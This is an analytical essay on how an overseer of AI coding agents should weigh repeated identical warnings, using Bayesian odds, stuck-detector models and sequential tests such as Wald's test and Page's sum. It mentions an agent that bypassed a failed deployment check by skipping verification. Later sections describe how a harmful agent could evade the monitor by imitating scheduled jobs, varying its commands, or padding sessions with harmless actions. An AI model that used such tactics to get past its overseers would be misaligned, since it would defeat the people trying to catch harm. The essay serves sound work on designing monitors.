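# Should repeated identical warnings make an automated overseer more or less suspicious?

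## What counts as a repeated warning

An automated overseer is a system that checks what an AI agent does and raises a warning when an action looks harmful. It may be a small classifier, a large language model, a person, or a chain of these. Overseers now monitor many coding agents, which are language models that run commands and edit files on a developer's computer. An overseer often raises the same warning more than once, and whoever receives it has to decide what the repetition means.

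Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to clean up old branches, the parallel copies of a code base that hold unfinished work. The agent issues a command that would delete branches from the team's shared server, and the overseer flags it. An hour later, the log contains three warnings with the same text about the same command. The developer could now think harm is more likely, less likely, or exactly as likely as after the first warning.

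The case for more suspicion is that an agent that made a mistake should change course once it is stopped, so one that tries twice more seems intent on the outcome. The case for less is that a badly fitted rule typically produces constant repetition. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, tells its users that repeated denials for the same destination usually mean the overseer is missing context. The case for no change is that an overseer that receives the same input three times will tend to give the same answer each time, in which case the later answers add no information. Each case can be correct, because different events can leave the same three warnings in a log.

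### Three events that look alike

Claude Code provides examples. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains that people who must approve every command eventually stop paying close attention. In auto mode, a second model checks shell commands, web requests and other risky actions before they run, and blocks those that look dangerous. Each block is both a warning and a refusal to let the action run.

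A warning may repeat because the agent acted again. After a block, the agent is told to find a safer path and not to route around the boundary, and it may then retry. Some retries are innocent. The overseer blocks certain recursive deletions when it cannot determine what a variable in the command refers to, and according to Anthropic's documentation, the block clears when the agent reruns the deletion with the exact path written out. A developer can also open the list of denied actions and mark one for retry, in which case the developer chose to repeat it. Other retries are worse than the original attempt. In one case that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a deployment command failed a preliminary check and the agent ran it again with a flag that skipped verification.

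A detector can also fire more than once on a single act. Claude Code's overseer first runs a fast filter that gives a yes or no. If the filter flags an action, a slower stage reasons about the same input at length, so a log that recorded both stages could show two flags for one command. Delegation can also produce repeats. When the main agent gives work to a subagent, the overseer checks the subagent's actions one by one, then reviews the whole history before the results go back, so one attempted deletion could be flagged when it happens and again at the hand-back. Such repeats are routine in server monitoring. Rootly, a company that sells alerting software, notes that one monitor can fire every minute until somebody fixes the underlying problem. The unhealthy server is a lasting cause, meaning that it keeps producing the same warning even though nothing new has happened.

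The last possibility is that one warning arrived more than once. Prometheus is a widely used open-source monitoring system, and its *Alerts API* instructs the programs that report to it to re-send every active alert at regular intervals until the problem ends. Its notification component can also duplicate messages. In *Prometheus Alert handle/resolve handling*, Rampke (2020) told a developer building on it that the component errs toward notifying too often rather than too seldom when it cannot determine what the recipient already has. A count of such messages partly measures how reliable the network is.

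A repeated warning shows new behaviour by the agent only if it reports a new act. A second check of an old act may provide more evidence about that act if it uses information the first check lacked, but a second delivery of the same warning provides no new evidence about the agent. To distinguish these three cases later, a log needs a separate identifier for each action, each detector run and each message. The developer in the example cannot tell from the warning's text alone which case occurred.

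### Identical on which fields

Two warnings count as identical when they match on the fields someone has chosen to compare. In Prometheus, for example, every alert carries labels, such as its name, and annotations, such as a summary or a description. Prometheus compares only the labels, so it treats two alerts with the same labels as one even if their descriptions differ. Engineers call this deduplication.

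Rootly offers two ways to compare alerts. In the first, the customer picks a stable identifier from the alert, and anything with the same identifier joins the alert already open. The second compares the whole message byte for byte, so a single changed character starts a new alert. Both can group alerts incorrectly. Rootly warns against using free text and timestamps, which vary between reports of the same problem, and loose identifiers, which can merge unrelated events.

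The right fields depend on what the warning is for. GuardDuty, the threat-detection service in Amazon's cloud, watches among other things for attackers who guess passwords to log in to a machine remotely. AWS's *GuardDuty finding aggregation* describes how repeated attempts against one machine raise a counter on a single finding, while the same activity against a second machine opens a new one. If a different attacker joins in against the first machine, the finding stays the same and the newest remote address replaces the older one. That is sensible for AWS's purpose, because the finding stands for a badly protected machine. It would be a poor design for an overseer whose question is whether one particular agent keeps trying, since the identity of whoever is acting is exactly the detail that the update overwrites. (The full record survives in separate logs.)

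Claude Code's notices raise the same difficulty. When a command is blocked, the notice names the rule it broke, such as "Data Exfiltration", but the user has to open another screen to see the command. Three identical notices could therefore mean that an agent tried the same upload three times or that it tried three different ways to send data out of the network. The second is much more worrying. Commands with the same effect can also be worded differently. Anthropic cautions that a rule requiring human approval for commands that begin with "git push", which sends code to a server, does not match the same operation when an option comes between "git" and "push". An agent can therefore get past this kind of text comparison without intending to.

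Anthropic instructs its overseer to do the opposite and judge an action by its real effect, whatever its wording. This is the better standard for counting repeats, but it is much harder to apply mechanically because someone or something must first decide which commands have the same effect.

### Suspicion, attention and the decision to notify

Much of the confusion about repeated warnings comes from conflating suspicion with attention, when one can rise as the other falls. Suspicion is the probability, given everything seen so far, that the agent is doing something harmful. Attention is the probability that a person or another model examines the warning.

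In an experiment reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which Claude Code asked for permission before each command. The vendor replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous one. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Most of the requests were harmless and they weren't copies of one warning, so the result concerns the volume of requests. Still, it shows that people can react less to a danger even when the danger hasn't decreased.

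The computer scientist Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, mentions old advice from security circles that the best time to get past an electronic alarm is during the working day, when false alarms have made the guards less likely to check for a real break-in.

Whether to notify someone is a further, separate decision. Prometheus' *Alertmanager* lets an operator silence alerts that match a chosen pattern for a set time. It can also mute a group of alerts while a more general one is active, so that an operator who is told an entire cluster of servers is unreachable doesn't also get hundreds of messages about the individual machines. In both cases the alerts keep firing and only the messages stop, so a lack of messages is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

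Coding agents have the same layer. In Claude Code, a blocked command normally goes back to the agent with a reason, and work continues. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* adds that if an agent keeps attempting blocked actions, the user will eventually get a permission prompt, so a count of blocked actions, rather than the verdict on any single action, determines when a person has to step in. When the overseer flags a subagent's work at the hand-back, it notifies the agent that delegated the task.

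### What one warning is worth

How far a single warning should raise suspicion depends first on two error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that draw a warning. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that draw none. Together they give the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the warning is if the agent is doing harm than if it is not:

likelihood ratio = (1 − miss rate) / false-positive rate

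The remaining ingredient is the prior odds, the odds of harm before the warning arrived. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

odds after the warning = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Anthropic published both error rates for Claude Code's overseer in March 2026. Of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, the overseer blocked 0.4%, or about 40. Of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but exceeded what the user had authorised, it missed 17%, or about nine. The likelihood ratio of one warning is therefore 0.83/0.004, which means a warning is about 207 times as likely for an overeager action as for an ordinary one.

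If the prior odds are 1 to 10,000, meaning one harmful action for every 10,000 harmless ones, multiplying by 207 gives odds of about 207 to 10,000, and suspicion rises from 0.01% to about 2%. Among a million actions, about 100 would be harmful, and the overseer would catch 83 of them. It would also block about 4,000 harmless ones, so 83 of some 4,083 warnings would be correct.

With only 52 cases, a standard 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also omits harm that nobody noticed, because it includes only actions that an employee denied or that somebody flagged afterwards. This uncertainty has a fairly small effect on the likelihood ratio, which would be 175 at a miss rate of 30% and about 227 at 9%. Doubling the false-positive rate to 0.8% would halve the ratio.

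Anthropic has also strengthened the overseer since March, when it ran on Sonnet 4.6. It now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. Anthropic reported in August that the safety company Apollo Research had inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and that the overseer's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. In the experiment with paid testers, the overseer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. These figures come from different sets of commands, and Anthropic cautions against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic. The August article also doesn't include a new false-positive rate, so we can't calculate a new likelihood ratio. The March figures are best treated as a worked example, not a measurement of the present system.

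The likelihood ratio of 207 is also an average over every rule and every user. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, pushes to a company's own repositories are among the most common false positives, because the overseer treats an unlisted destination as external. If nobody has listed the company's servers, this warning may appear whether or not the agent is misbehaving, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. For related reasons, a second identical warning does not automatically multiply the odds of misbehavior by another 207.

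The result depends heavily on the prior odds, which are an assumption. At prior odds of 1 to 100, one warning would bring suspicion to about 67%; at 1 to 100,000, to about 0.2%. There is little public evidence on the true figure. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's monitoring of its own internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over tens of millions of sessions, and that many of the alerts came from deliberate testing. That is at most one alert in tens of thousands of sessions. But a session contains many actions and an alert is not a confirmed harm, so the comparison suggests only that 1 to 10,000 is not an absurd starting assumption.

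Axelsson reached almost the same figure of 2% by a different calculation. He imagined a small computer installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. With 100 false alarms a day, at most two alarms in 102 would be real, and he thought no one would then care when the alarm went off. For two thirds of alarms to be real, even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. Axelsson did not test his belief that people would stop caring, but it connects suspicion with attention, since correctly judging that alarms deserve little suspicion can lead people to pay less attention to them.

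Whether 2% is enough to act on depends on how disruptive the response is. If a check always prevents the harm, it is worth doing when the harm would be more than about 50 times as bad as the disruption from the check. After a mistaken refusal in Claude Code, the agent usually has to retry only once, using another way to do the task, so it makes sense to block 4,000 harmless actions in a million to stop 83 harmful ones. Interrupting a person 4,083 times to catch the same 83 is much harder to justify, and it would probably make that person less likely to read the warnings that matter.

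## When a second identical warning is new evidence

In the worked example, one warning brings suspicion to about 2%. The effect of a second identical warning depends on r1, the chance that a first warning about a harmful agent is repeated, and r0, the same chance for a harmless agent.

### How a repeat changes the odds

The chance of getting both warnings from a harmful agent is the chance of the first multiplied by r1. For a harmless agent, it is the chance of the first multiplied by r0. Putting both into Bayes' rule gives:

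odds after two warnings = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the first warning × (r1 / r0)

Multiplying the prior odds by the first likelihood ratio gives odds of about 207 to 10,000, which is the 2%. The repeat multiplies those odds by r1/r0, so suspicion rises if harmful agents are more likely than harmless ones to cause a repeat, falls if they are less likely to, and stays the same if they are equally likely to. This holds whether or not the two warnings are independent, because r1 and r0 are already conditional on the first warning.

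Both warnings have to bear on the same hypothesis. The earlier calculation was about single actions. From here on, a harmful agent is one pursuing a harmful course of action, such as deleting branches nobody asked it to delete, and the assumed starting odds of 1 to 10,000 are the odds that an agent is harmful in this sense.

| How the warnings are related | r1 | r0 | r1/r0 | Suspicion after the repeat |
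|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent given the truth | 0.83 | 0.004 | 207 | 81% |
| The second is a copy of the first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| Harmful agents persist and most harmless ones stop | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 17% |
| A harmless cause persists | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 1.1% |

Two warnings are independent given the truth if, once we know whether the agent is harmful, the first doesn't help predict the second. In that case r1 is the overseer's detection rate and r0 is its false-positive rate, so every warning multiplies the odds by 207. A third would bring suspicion to 99.9%. But this requires each false alarm to have a 1 in 250 chance, regardless of any earlier alarms. A harmless agent would then trigger three in a row only about once in 16 million tries, which is hard to believe of any system that has ever had a badly fitted rule.

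A copy arrives whether or not the agent is harmful, so it should not change the overseer's suspicion. The last two rows use made-up values to show how much the result depends on r0. In both, half of the harmful agents cause a repeat. Suspicion rises eightfold if only 1 in 20 harmless agents causes a repeat, and falls by almost half if 9 in 10 do.

The same reasoning applies when the warning doesn't repeat. Silence multiplies the odds by (1 − r1)/(1 − r0). With the values in the last row, that is a factor of 5, which raises suspicion from 2% to about 9%. A team that is reassured by a repeat should therefore be more worried when none comes, because the two outcomes can't both count in the agent's favour.

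### Why false alarms come in runs

Warnings are not independent given the truth if some settings produce more false alarms than others, even when no check affects the next. For example, an overseer might wrongly flag 0.1% of actions in 99% of harmless settings, but 30% in the remaining 1% because of a lasting cause such as an unlisted company server. The average false-positive rate is then 0.4%, the figure Anthropic published, but three quarters of the false warnings come from that 1% of settings. A harmless agent that has just been flagged is therefore probably in one of them, and the chance that its next action is flagged too is about 23%.

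If harmful agents still draw a second warning 83% of the time, r1/r0 is 3.7 and suspicion rises to about 7%. That is far below 81%, although both calculations use the same two published error rates. In general, if f is the average false-positive rate across settings,

r0 = f + (variance of the false-positive rate across settings) / f

so r0 equals the average rate only if every setting has the same one. Because f is small, even a little variation has a large effect.

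Harmful agents vary too. An overseer that has caught one kind of harm will probably catch the same kind again, which pushes r1 above 0.83. But a probability can't exceed 1, so r1 can grow by at most a fifth, while r0 could grow 250-fold. This is the main reason to expect a repeat to be much weaker evidence than a first warning, though it can still be strong evidence, as the ratio of 3.7 shows.

### When the detector may be at fault

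So far there have been two hypotheses, that the agent is harmful and that it is harmless. Someone who hears the same alarm for the tenth time usually considers a third, that the detector is broken. Including it changes the calculation considerably.

After one warning, the chance of harm is 2%. If we assume a 10% chance that the detector is stuck and will flag this kind of action every time, that leaves an 88% chance that a working detector has made an isolated mistake about a harmless agent. Each new warning multiplies the chance of harm by 0.83, of an isolated mistake by 0.004 and of a stuck detector by 1. We then rescale the three results to add up to 100%.

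| Warnings so far | Harmful agent | Faulty detector | Isolated mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| 2 | 14% | 83% | 3% |
| 3 | 12% | 88% | about 0% |
| 10 | 4% | 96% | about 0% |

The second warning makes harm about seven times as probable and a fault about eight times as probable. An isolated mistake becomes less probable, and nearly all of the probability it loses shifts to a fault, which was already more probable than harm. From the third warning on, suspicion of the agent falls. A stuck detector always gives a warning, whereas a working one would miss 17% of a harmful agent's actions, so each additional warning is slightly stronger evidence for a fault than for harm.

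If the detector couldn't get stuck, two warnings would put the probability of harm at 81%. A one-in-ten chance that it is stuck lowers that to 14%. Anyone who multiplies likelihood ratios without allowing for a fault is in effect assuming that the detector can't break, and repeated warnings from a broken detector will make them nearly certain of harm.

If the detector is stuck, its warnings give no information about the agent, so suspicion goes back to what it was before any warning. The table therefore doesn't show that the agent is innocent. The agent may be misbehaving unobserved, and somebody has to repair the detector to find out.

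### Copies, instruments and varied evidence

Philosophers have worked on the same problem, mostly in writing about scientific experiments. The best-known image for the copy comes from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), which describes a person who is unsure when a train leaves and tries to check by picturing the page of the timetable. Wittgenstein denies that this is a check, because nothing has tested the picture either. He compares it to buying more copies of a newspaper to make sure that a story in it is right. He writes that justification means appealing to "something independent".

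The newspaper example fits the formula exactly, although he was writing about private memory and offers no theory of probability. Every copy carries the story whether or not the story is true, so r1 and r0 are both 1. A second copy can at most show that the printer didn't garble the first, just as a re-sent alert can confirm that the original message arrived intact.

Scientists often rely on the thesis that, other things being equal, varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more than repeated evidence does. In 2011 the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, and its members asked for independent measurements. Another group, ICARUS, used the same particle beam with a different detector, so its result was partly independent. A defect in OPERA's equipment turned out to explain the apparent speed, and no number of identical reruns would have revealed it.

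Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, proved that the thesis can fail. In the simplest form of their model, an instrument is reliable with probability r, in which case it is always right. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability a whatever the truth is. They compared two positive reports from one instrument with one positive report from each of two separate instruments that have the same r and a. The separate instruments give stronger confirmation only if

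(1 − a)(1 − r) < 0.5

Suppose an instrument has only a 20% chance of being reliable and, if it is a randomiser, reports yes one time in ten. One positive report multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by 3.5. A second positive report raises the total factor to about 12 if it comes from a separate instrument of the same kind, and to 26 if it comes from the same instrument. For the same instrument, r1 is 0.74 and r0 is 0.10, compared with 0.28 and 0.08 for a new one. A randomiser that rarely reports yes is unlikely to do so twice in a row, so the second yes is good evidence that the instrument works, which also makes the first yes more credible.

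The proof is correct, but it depends on an assumption about how an unreliable instrument behaves. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that unreliable sources in science are more often biased than random. Claveau imagines an economist who computes a correlation from unsuitable data and then enters the same command again. The model of Bovens and Hartmann implies that the second matching answer should increase the economist's trust in the data. It shouldn't, because the software would return the same number whether or not the data were suitable.

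Claveau therefore replaced the randomiser with a source that has a fixed bias and always gives the same answer. He proved that a second report from such a source adds nothing, just as a second copy of the same newspaper adds nothing for Wittgenstein's buyer. With the numbers above, two reports from one biased instrument leave the odds at 3.5 times their starting value, while reports from two separate instruments still raise them to about 12 times.

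The right model for an automated overseer depends on how it makes mistakes. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time it checks the same command, as in Claveau's model. A language model can answer differently on a second run, so part of its error behaves like the randomiser, and rerunning it can reveal that a verdict was due to chance. But missing context, such as the fact that a server belongs to the company, will mislead it on every run. Running the same check five times and taking a vote would remove the chance errors but not the errors caused by missing context.

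Claveau also considered sources that share some but not all of their reasons for being wrong, and found cases in which more independence gave weaker confirmation. These cases arose only when each source was at least 82% likely to be unreliable, and they disappear under another measure of partial independence.

*The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, by Claveau and Grenier, gives a more troubling example. A source is 75% likely to be reliable, and the hypothesis starts at 50%. The source can look for two signs of the hypothesis, each of which appears in 33% of cases if the hypothesis is true and in 1% if it is false. One positive report raises the hypothesis to 79%. A second positive report about the same sign leaves it at 79%, but one about the other sign lowers it to 67%, because a source biased towards yes is now a more likely explanation than two uncommon signs both appearing. The probability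 of that bias rises from 8% to 39% after the first report, and to 67% after the report about the other sign.

From their figures, r1 for the report about the other sign works out to about 0.50 and r0 to about 0.92. These are close to the values in the last row of the first table, where a repeat lowers suspicion, and here they arise even though the source is probably reliable. An overseer that flags an agent for deleting files and then for leaking data could be in this position if both offences are uncommon even among harmful agents. Both warnings come from a single overseer, so they can be evidence about the overseer as well as varied evidence about the agent. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety thesis is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions, although variety helps in most cases in their model.

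In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes let a reliable source make random errors and a biased one occasionally give a negative report, which is closer to how real detectors behave. The thesis fails here too, for a different reason. They conclude that we can't judge what a repeated result is worth without first specifying how the source goes wrong. That seems right, and it is more useful to someone running an overseer than a general preference for variety.

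A common idea is to ask a second language model to confirm the first one's warning. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave twelve models suggested answers from outside sources and measured how often they adopted them. The models more readily adopted errors they were already likely to make. On some logic problems, models that had correctly rejected an answer when asked to check it went on to use it 93 to 100% of the time. These tasks were not reviews of warnings, but they give reason to fear that a second model will often repeat the first one's verdict if shown it, in which case its agreement would add little evidence. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the second model came from a different family, had not seen the verdict, and had facts the first one lacked.

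Kawada and Kellis also found that several pieces of evidence together moved the models by less than the sum of their separate effects, and that the order of the evidence mattered. A language model that reads a log of repeated warnings may therefore discount the repetition somewhat, but there is no reason to expect it to do so by the right amount.

### A nightly job, a stuck sensor and a slow theft

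For example, a job might copy a database to an outside server at two every morning and trigger the same warning each time. If it is an ordinary backup, a repeat is almost certain, so r0 is about 0.98. If half of harmful agents schedule their copying just as reliably and the other half copy the data once and stop, then r1 is 0.49. The ratio r1/r0 is one half, so the first repeat lowers suspicion from 2% to 1%.

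Halving suspicion again every night would be a bad mistake. After the first repeat, the only harmful agents still possible are those that act on a schedule, and they are as likely as a backup to cause a warning the next night. Every later ratio is therefore 1, and suspicion stays at 1%. Halving it nightly would bring it below one in a billion within a month, and the overseer would in effect have approved a harmful agent for keeping to a schedule. From the third warning on, the values of r1 and r0 have to take all earlier warnings into account.

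Seeing the same warning on more nights can't settle the matter, but checking who created the schedule and who owns the outside server probably can.

A stuck sensor is easier to deal with because it can be tested. Bovens and Hartmann describe calibrating an archaeological dating method on objects with dates chiselled into them. The equivalent for an overseer is to submit an action known to be harmless and see whether it triggers the warning. In the faulty-detector table, suspicion after two warnings was 14%. If the detector gives no warning on the test, it isn't stuck, and suspicion rises above 80%. If it does give a warning, suspicion falls below 0.1%. The test is far more informative than the next eight warnings, which together only lower suspicion from 14% to 4%.

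The test action has to resemble the flagged one. A rule that flags every upload to a particular server, harmful or not, would pass any test that involved deleting a temporary file.

The slow theft is the hardest of the three cases. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 customer records in 100 uploads of 100 records each, and each upload draws the same warning. A legitimate synchronisation job might produce an identical log, in which case r1 and r0 are about equal and suspicion stays at 2% however many warnings arrive.

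Yet the right decision can change even though suspicion hasn't. If a check is as disruptive as losing ten records, then by the 50-to-1 rule worked out earlier for a suspicion of 2%, it is justified once more than 500 records are at stake. A single upload of 100 records doesn't justify one. After five identical uploads, it is reasonable to expect the transfer to continue, which puts thousands of records at stake. A check can no longer save the first 500, but it can save the rest. An overseer that judges each upload separately will let all 100 uploads through, and each decision will be correct by that overseer's standard.

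Identical warnings can also come from different uploads. An agent retrying after a network failure sends the same 100 records again, while a thief sends the next 100. An overseer can tell these two apart using a log of which data left and how much in total, but the log isn't enough to distinguish a thief from a synchronisation job. For that, somebody has to check whether the destination should be receiving the records.

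A harmful agent may also know how the overseer treats repeated warnings. If repeats lower suspicion because harmless jobs cause most of them, the agent gains by behaving like a harmless job. Once it repeats as often as those jobs do, r1 equals r0 and repeats no longer justify lowering suspicion. If repeats raise suspicion, the agent gains by varying its actions until the warnings no longer match. Any fixed policy on repeats therefore gives a capable agent a reason to change the repeat rate that the policy depends on. Lowering suspicion is the riskier policy because a routine scheduled job is easy to imitate.

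### What it would take to estimate r1 and r0

Published error rates don't give r1 or r0, because they come from counting actions one at a time. Estimating r1 and r0 requires a set of first warnings, a reliable verdict on whether each agent was harmful, and a record of whether a matching warning followed within a fixed time. The set must include first warnings that weren't repeated, because a collection of only repeated warnings can't show how often repeats happen.

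The log also needs the separate identifiers mentioned earlier, because otherwise re-sent messages could raise both r1 and r0. And it has to record how many chances there were for a repeat. If a session ends one minute after the first warning, the absence of a second is weak evidence about the agent.

r0 should be fairly easy to estimate because there are many false warnings. If 5% of the 4,000 false warnings in the worked example had a repeat, the margin of error would be less than one percentage point.

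Harmful cases are much rarer. In Anthropic's sample of 52 overeager actions, the overseer caught about 43. If half of those 43 had a repeat, a 95% interval for r1 would run from about 0.35 to 0.65. With r0 at 0.05, suspicion after the repeat would be between 13% and 21%, which is precise enough for most purposes. With r0 at 0.9, it would be between 0.8% and 1.5%, so a repeat would still clearly lower suspicion. But if r0 were around 0.5, 43 cases would be too few to tell whether a repeat should raise or lower suspicion.

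Planted attacks can supply more harmful cases, as they did when Apollo Research tested Claude Code's overseer. But the resulting r1 would apply only to attackers who behave like the testers, and it would be too low if a tester stopped after one attempt. A repeat rate from a system that blocks actions also doesn't carry over to one that only records warnings, because a blocked agent may retry, change its method or give up.

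Where the data allow it, both numbers should come from a single rule and a single kind of setting. The average r0 of 0.23 from the earlier mixture of good and bad settings is much too high for a company that has listed its servers and too low for one that hasn't.

The verdicts may be the weakest part of the data. If reviewers close repeated warnings without looking, and the log counts those cases as harmless, the estimate of r0 goes up and the estimate of r1 misses real harm. The next version of the overseer will learn to treat repeats as reassuring, and reviewers will have even less reason to look. The remedy is to pick some repeats at random and investigate them fully, including those that everyone is sure are harmless. At a suspicion of 1%, it takes about 300 investigations to have a 95% chance of finding even one harmful case.

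## Adding warnings up with sequential tests

The calculations so far covered one or two warnings, but an overseer may check hundreds of actions in a session, most of which draw no warning. It needs a rule for when the total evidence is enough to act on. Sequential tests supply such a rule by updating after every action and stopping once the evidence is strong enough.

### Wald's test

The statistician Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced the standard version. It uses the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, because logarithms turn repeated multiplication into a running sum. With the illustrative error rates used earlier, a miss rate of 17% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%, every checked action adds one of two scores:

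warning: ln(0.83 / 0.004) = 5.34

quiet action: ln(0.17 / 0.996) = −1.77

A quiet action is one that the overseer checks without raising a warning. Whoever runs the test chooses α, the acceptable chance of flagging a harmless agent, and β, the desired chance of catching a harmful one. The test then goes as follows:

1. Start the sum at zero.
2. After each action, add its score.
3. If the sum reaches ln(β/α), flag the agent as harmful and stop.
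4. If the sum falls to ln((1 − β)/(1 − α)), clear the agent and stop.
5. Otherwise, wait for the next action.

Suppose α is 0.01% and β is 99%. The thresholds are then 9.20 and −4.61. Two warnings at the start bring the sum to 10.67, so the test flags the agent. Three quiet actions at the start bring the sum to −5.30, so the test clears the agent. A warning, a quiet action and another warning give 8.90, which is between the thresholds, so the test continues.

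The test doesn't use prior odds, but they should influence the choice of α. The current odds are the prior odds multiplied by e to the power of the sum. At prior odds of 1 to 10,000, an agent that only just reaches the threshold of 9.20 is about as likely to be harmful as not. With an α of 1%, the threshold would be 4.60, and a single warning would flag an agent even though the probability that it was harmful was only 2%.

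A short proof shows that the thresholds limit both error rates. If a sequence of results ends with the agent being flagged, the sum has reached ln(β/α), so that sequence is at least β/α times as probable for a harmful agent as for a harmless one. Adding up the probabilities of all such sequences shows that the chance of flagging a harmful agent is at least β/α times the chance of flagging a harmless one. The chance of flagging a harmful agent can't exceed 1, so the chance of flagging a harmless one is at most α/β, or 0.0101% in this example. By the same argument, the chance of clearing a harmful agent is at most (1 − β)/(1 − α), which is just over 1%.

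Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates at least as low as those of the sequential probability ratio test needs fewer observations on average. But adding a fixed score for each result assumes that the results are independent given the truth, and repeated warnings often aren't.

### An agent that turns harmful midway

Wald's test also assumes that an agent is harmful or harmless from start to finish. A coding agent might work normally for an hour and then read a web page containing malicious instructions. By then the test would have cleared it and stopped. If the overseer instead kept adding scores, 100 quiet actions would lower the sum to −177, and it would take 34 warnings in a row to bring it back above zero.

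In 1954 the statistician Page proposed a small change, the cumulative sum:

S = max(0, S + score)

The overseer flags the agent when S reaches the upper threshold. S can't fall below zero, so an agent can't build up a record of good behaviour that offsets later warnings. *Change Detection Algorithms*, a textbook chapter, explains that the plain sum tends to drift down before the change and up after it, so the useful quantity is how far the sum has risen from its lowest point. Page's sum measures that rise. It is equivalent to running Wald's test with a lower threshold of zero and restarting each time the test clears the agent.

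Schechter, Jung and Berger (2004) derived the same formula in a different way in *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*. They wanted to detect office computers that behave normally until a worm infects them, so they ran Wald's test backwards from the newest observation. That way, the test could reach a decision before it got to the normal behavior from before the infection. They proved that the formula above, which needs only one stored number per computer, flags a computer exactly when the backward test would.

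The disadvantage of Page's sum is that it never permanently clears an agent, so if it runs long enough it will eventually flag almost every harmless one. We therefore have to measure its false alarms by the number of actions between them. With a threshold of 9.20 and independent errors, it would flag a harmless agent about once in 62,000 actions.

Several recent monitors use the formula because it can add up signals that are too weak to act on individually. *SafeDream* (2026) applies it to conversations in which a user tries to wear down a model's safeguards over many turns. It converts each turn's risk score to log-odds, subtracts the average for harmless conversations and adds up what remains. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses it for agents that go wrong slowly. Each step in such a failure is easy to predict from the one before, so a detector with a short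 memory never fires.

### What silence is worth

With the scores above, three quiet actions almost exactly cancel a warning (5.34 − 5.30 leaves 0.03). But those scores assume that a harmful agent misbehaves in every action, which gives the overseer a new chance to catch it each time. An agent stealing records also reads files, runs tests and does much of the work the user asked for.

If a harmful agent misbehaves in only 5% of its actions, the chance that any one action triggers a warning is 0.05 × 0.83 + 0.95 × 0.004, or about 4.5%. For a harmless agent it is still 0.4%. The scores for a warning and for a quiet action both shrink, but the score for a quiet action shrinks much more.

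| | Scores assume harm in every action | Scores assume harm in 5% of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Score for a warning | 5.34 | 2.43 |
| Score for a quiet action | −1.77 | −0.042 |
| Quiet actions that cancel a warning | 3 | 57 |
| Warnings in a row needed to reach 9.20 | 2 | 4 |
| Average number of actions before Page's sum flags an agent that misbehaves in 5% of them | about 460 | about 135 |

The last row shows the effect of the wrong assumption. Such an agent does about 23 harmful things in 460 actions and about seven in 135. With the scores in the left-hand column, the sum tends to fall even while the agent is misbehaving. It reaches the threshold only when warnings happen to bunch together, so the delay is long but finite. *Many Steps into One* (2026), which studies when agents can safely reuse stored memories, discusses this kind of failure and points to a problem in a published proof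 that the delay is infinite in such cases.

An agent could exploit the left-hand scores by taking four ordinary actions after each harmful one, which would return Page's sum to zero every time. With the right-hand scores, four actions without a warning subtract only 0.17 from the 2.43 that a warning adds, so the overseer would flag the agent after four or five detected attempts. The overseer would react more slowly to an agent that misbehaves constantly, because it would need at least four warnings. That delay seems acceptable given how easily an agent can pad a session with harmless work.

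An action that raises no warning should count only if the overseer checked it. If the overseer was offline, there would have been no warning whether or not the agent was harmful, so the silence scores zero.

### Counting only first contacts

The best-documented use of Wald's test in security is against portscans, in which an attacker tries many addresses on a network to find a vulnerable server. In *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2004), Jung, Paxson and colleagues noticed that most of a scanner's connections fail because the scanner doesn't know which addresses are in use, while ordinary visitors' connections usually succeed. Their method, threshold random walk, treats each failure as evidence of scanning and each success as evidence against it.

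The two hypotheses are that a remote computer is harmless or that it is a scanner. Jung and colleagues assumed that 80% of a harmless computer's connections succeed and 20% of a scanner's do, and they set α at 1% and β at 99%. Each failure therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each success divides it by 4. The upper threshold is 99. Three failures bring the ratio to 64 and a fourth brings it to 256, so the method can't flag a computer before its fourth failure. In theory, it should need 5.4 addresses on average to catch a scanner.

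They tested it on a day of traffic from each of two research laboratories. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had about 6,000 active computers spread over some 130,000 addresses, and nearly 191,000 remote computers contacted it that day. The International Computer Science Institute had about 200 active computers and 512 addresses, and about 29,500 remote computers contacted it. The results exclude remote computers that tried fewer than four addresses, which is too few for the test to classify them.

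At Berkeley, the method flagged all 122 scanners that the laboratory's existing monitor, Bro, had found. It needed four addresses on average and six at most, whereas Bro needed 20. It wrongly flagged 33 of 2,811 apparently harmless computers (about 1.2%), and 29 of those 33 were web crawlers or proxies. At the smaller institute, it caught all seven known scanners and wrongly flagged none of 96 harmless computers. Across all categories, it caught 98% of the hostile computers at Berkeley and 97% at the institute.

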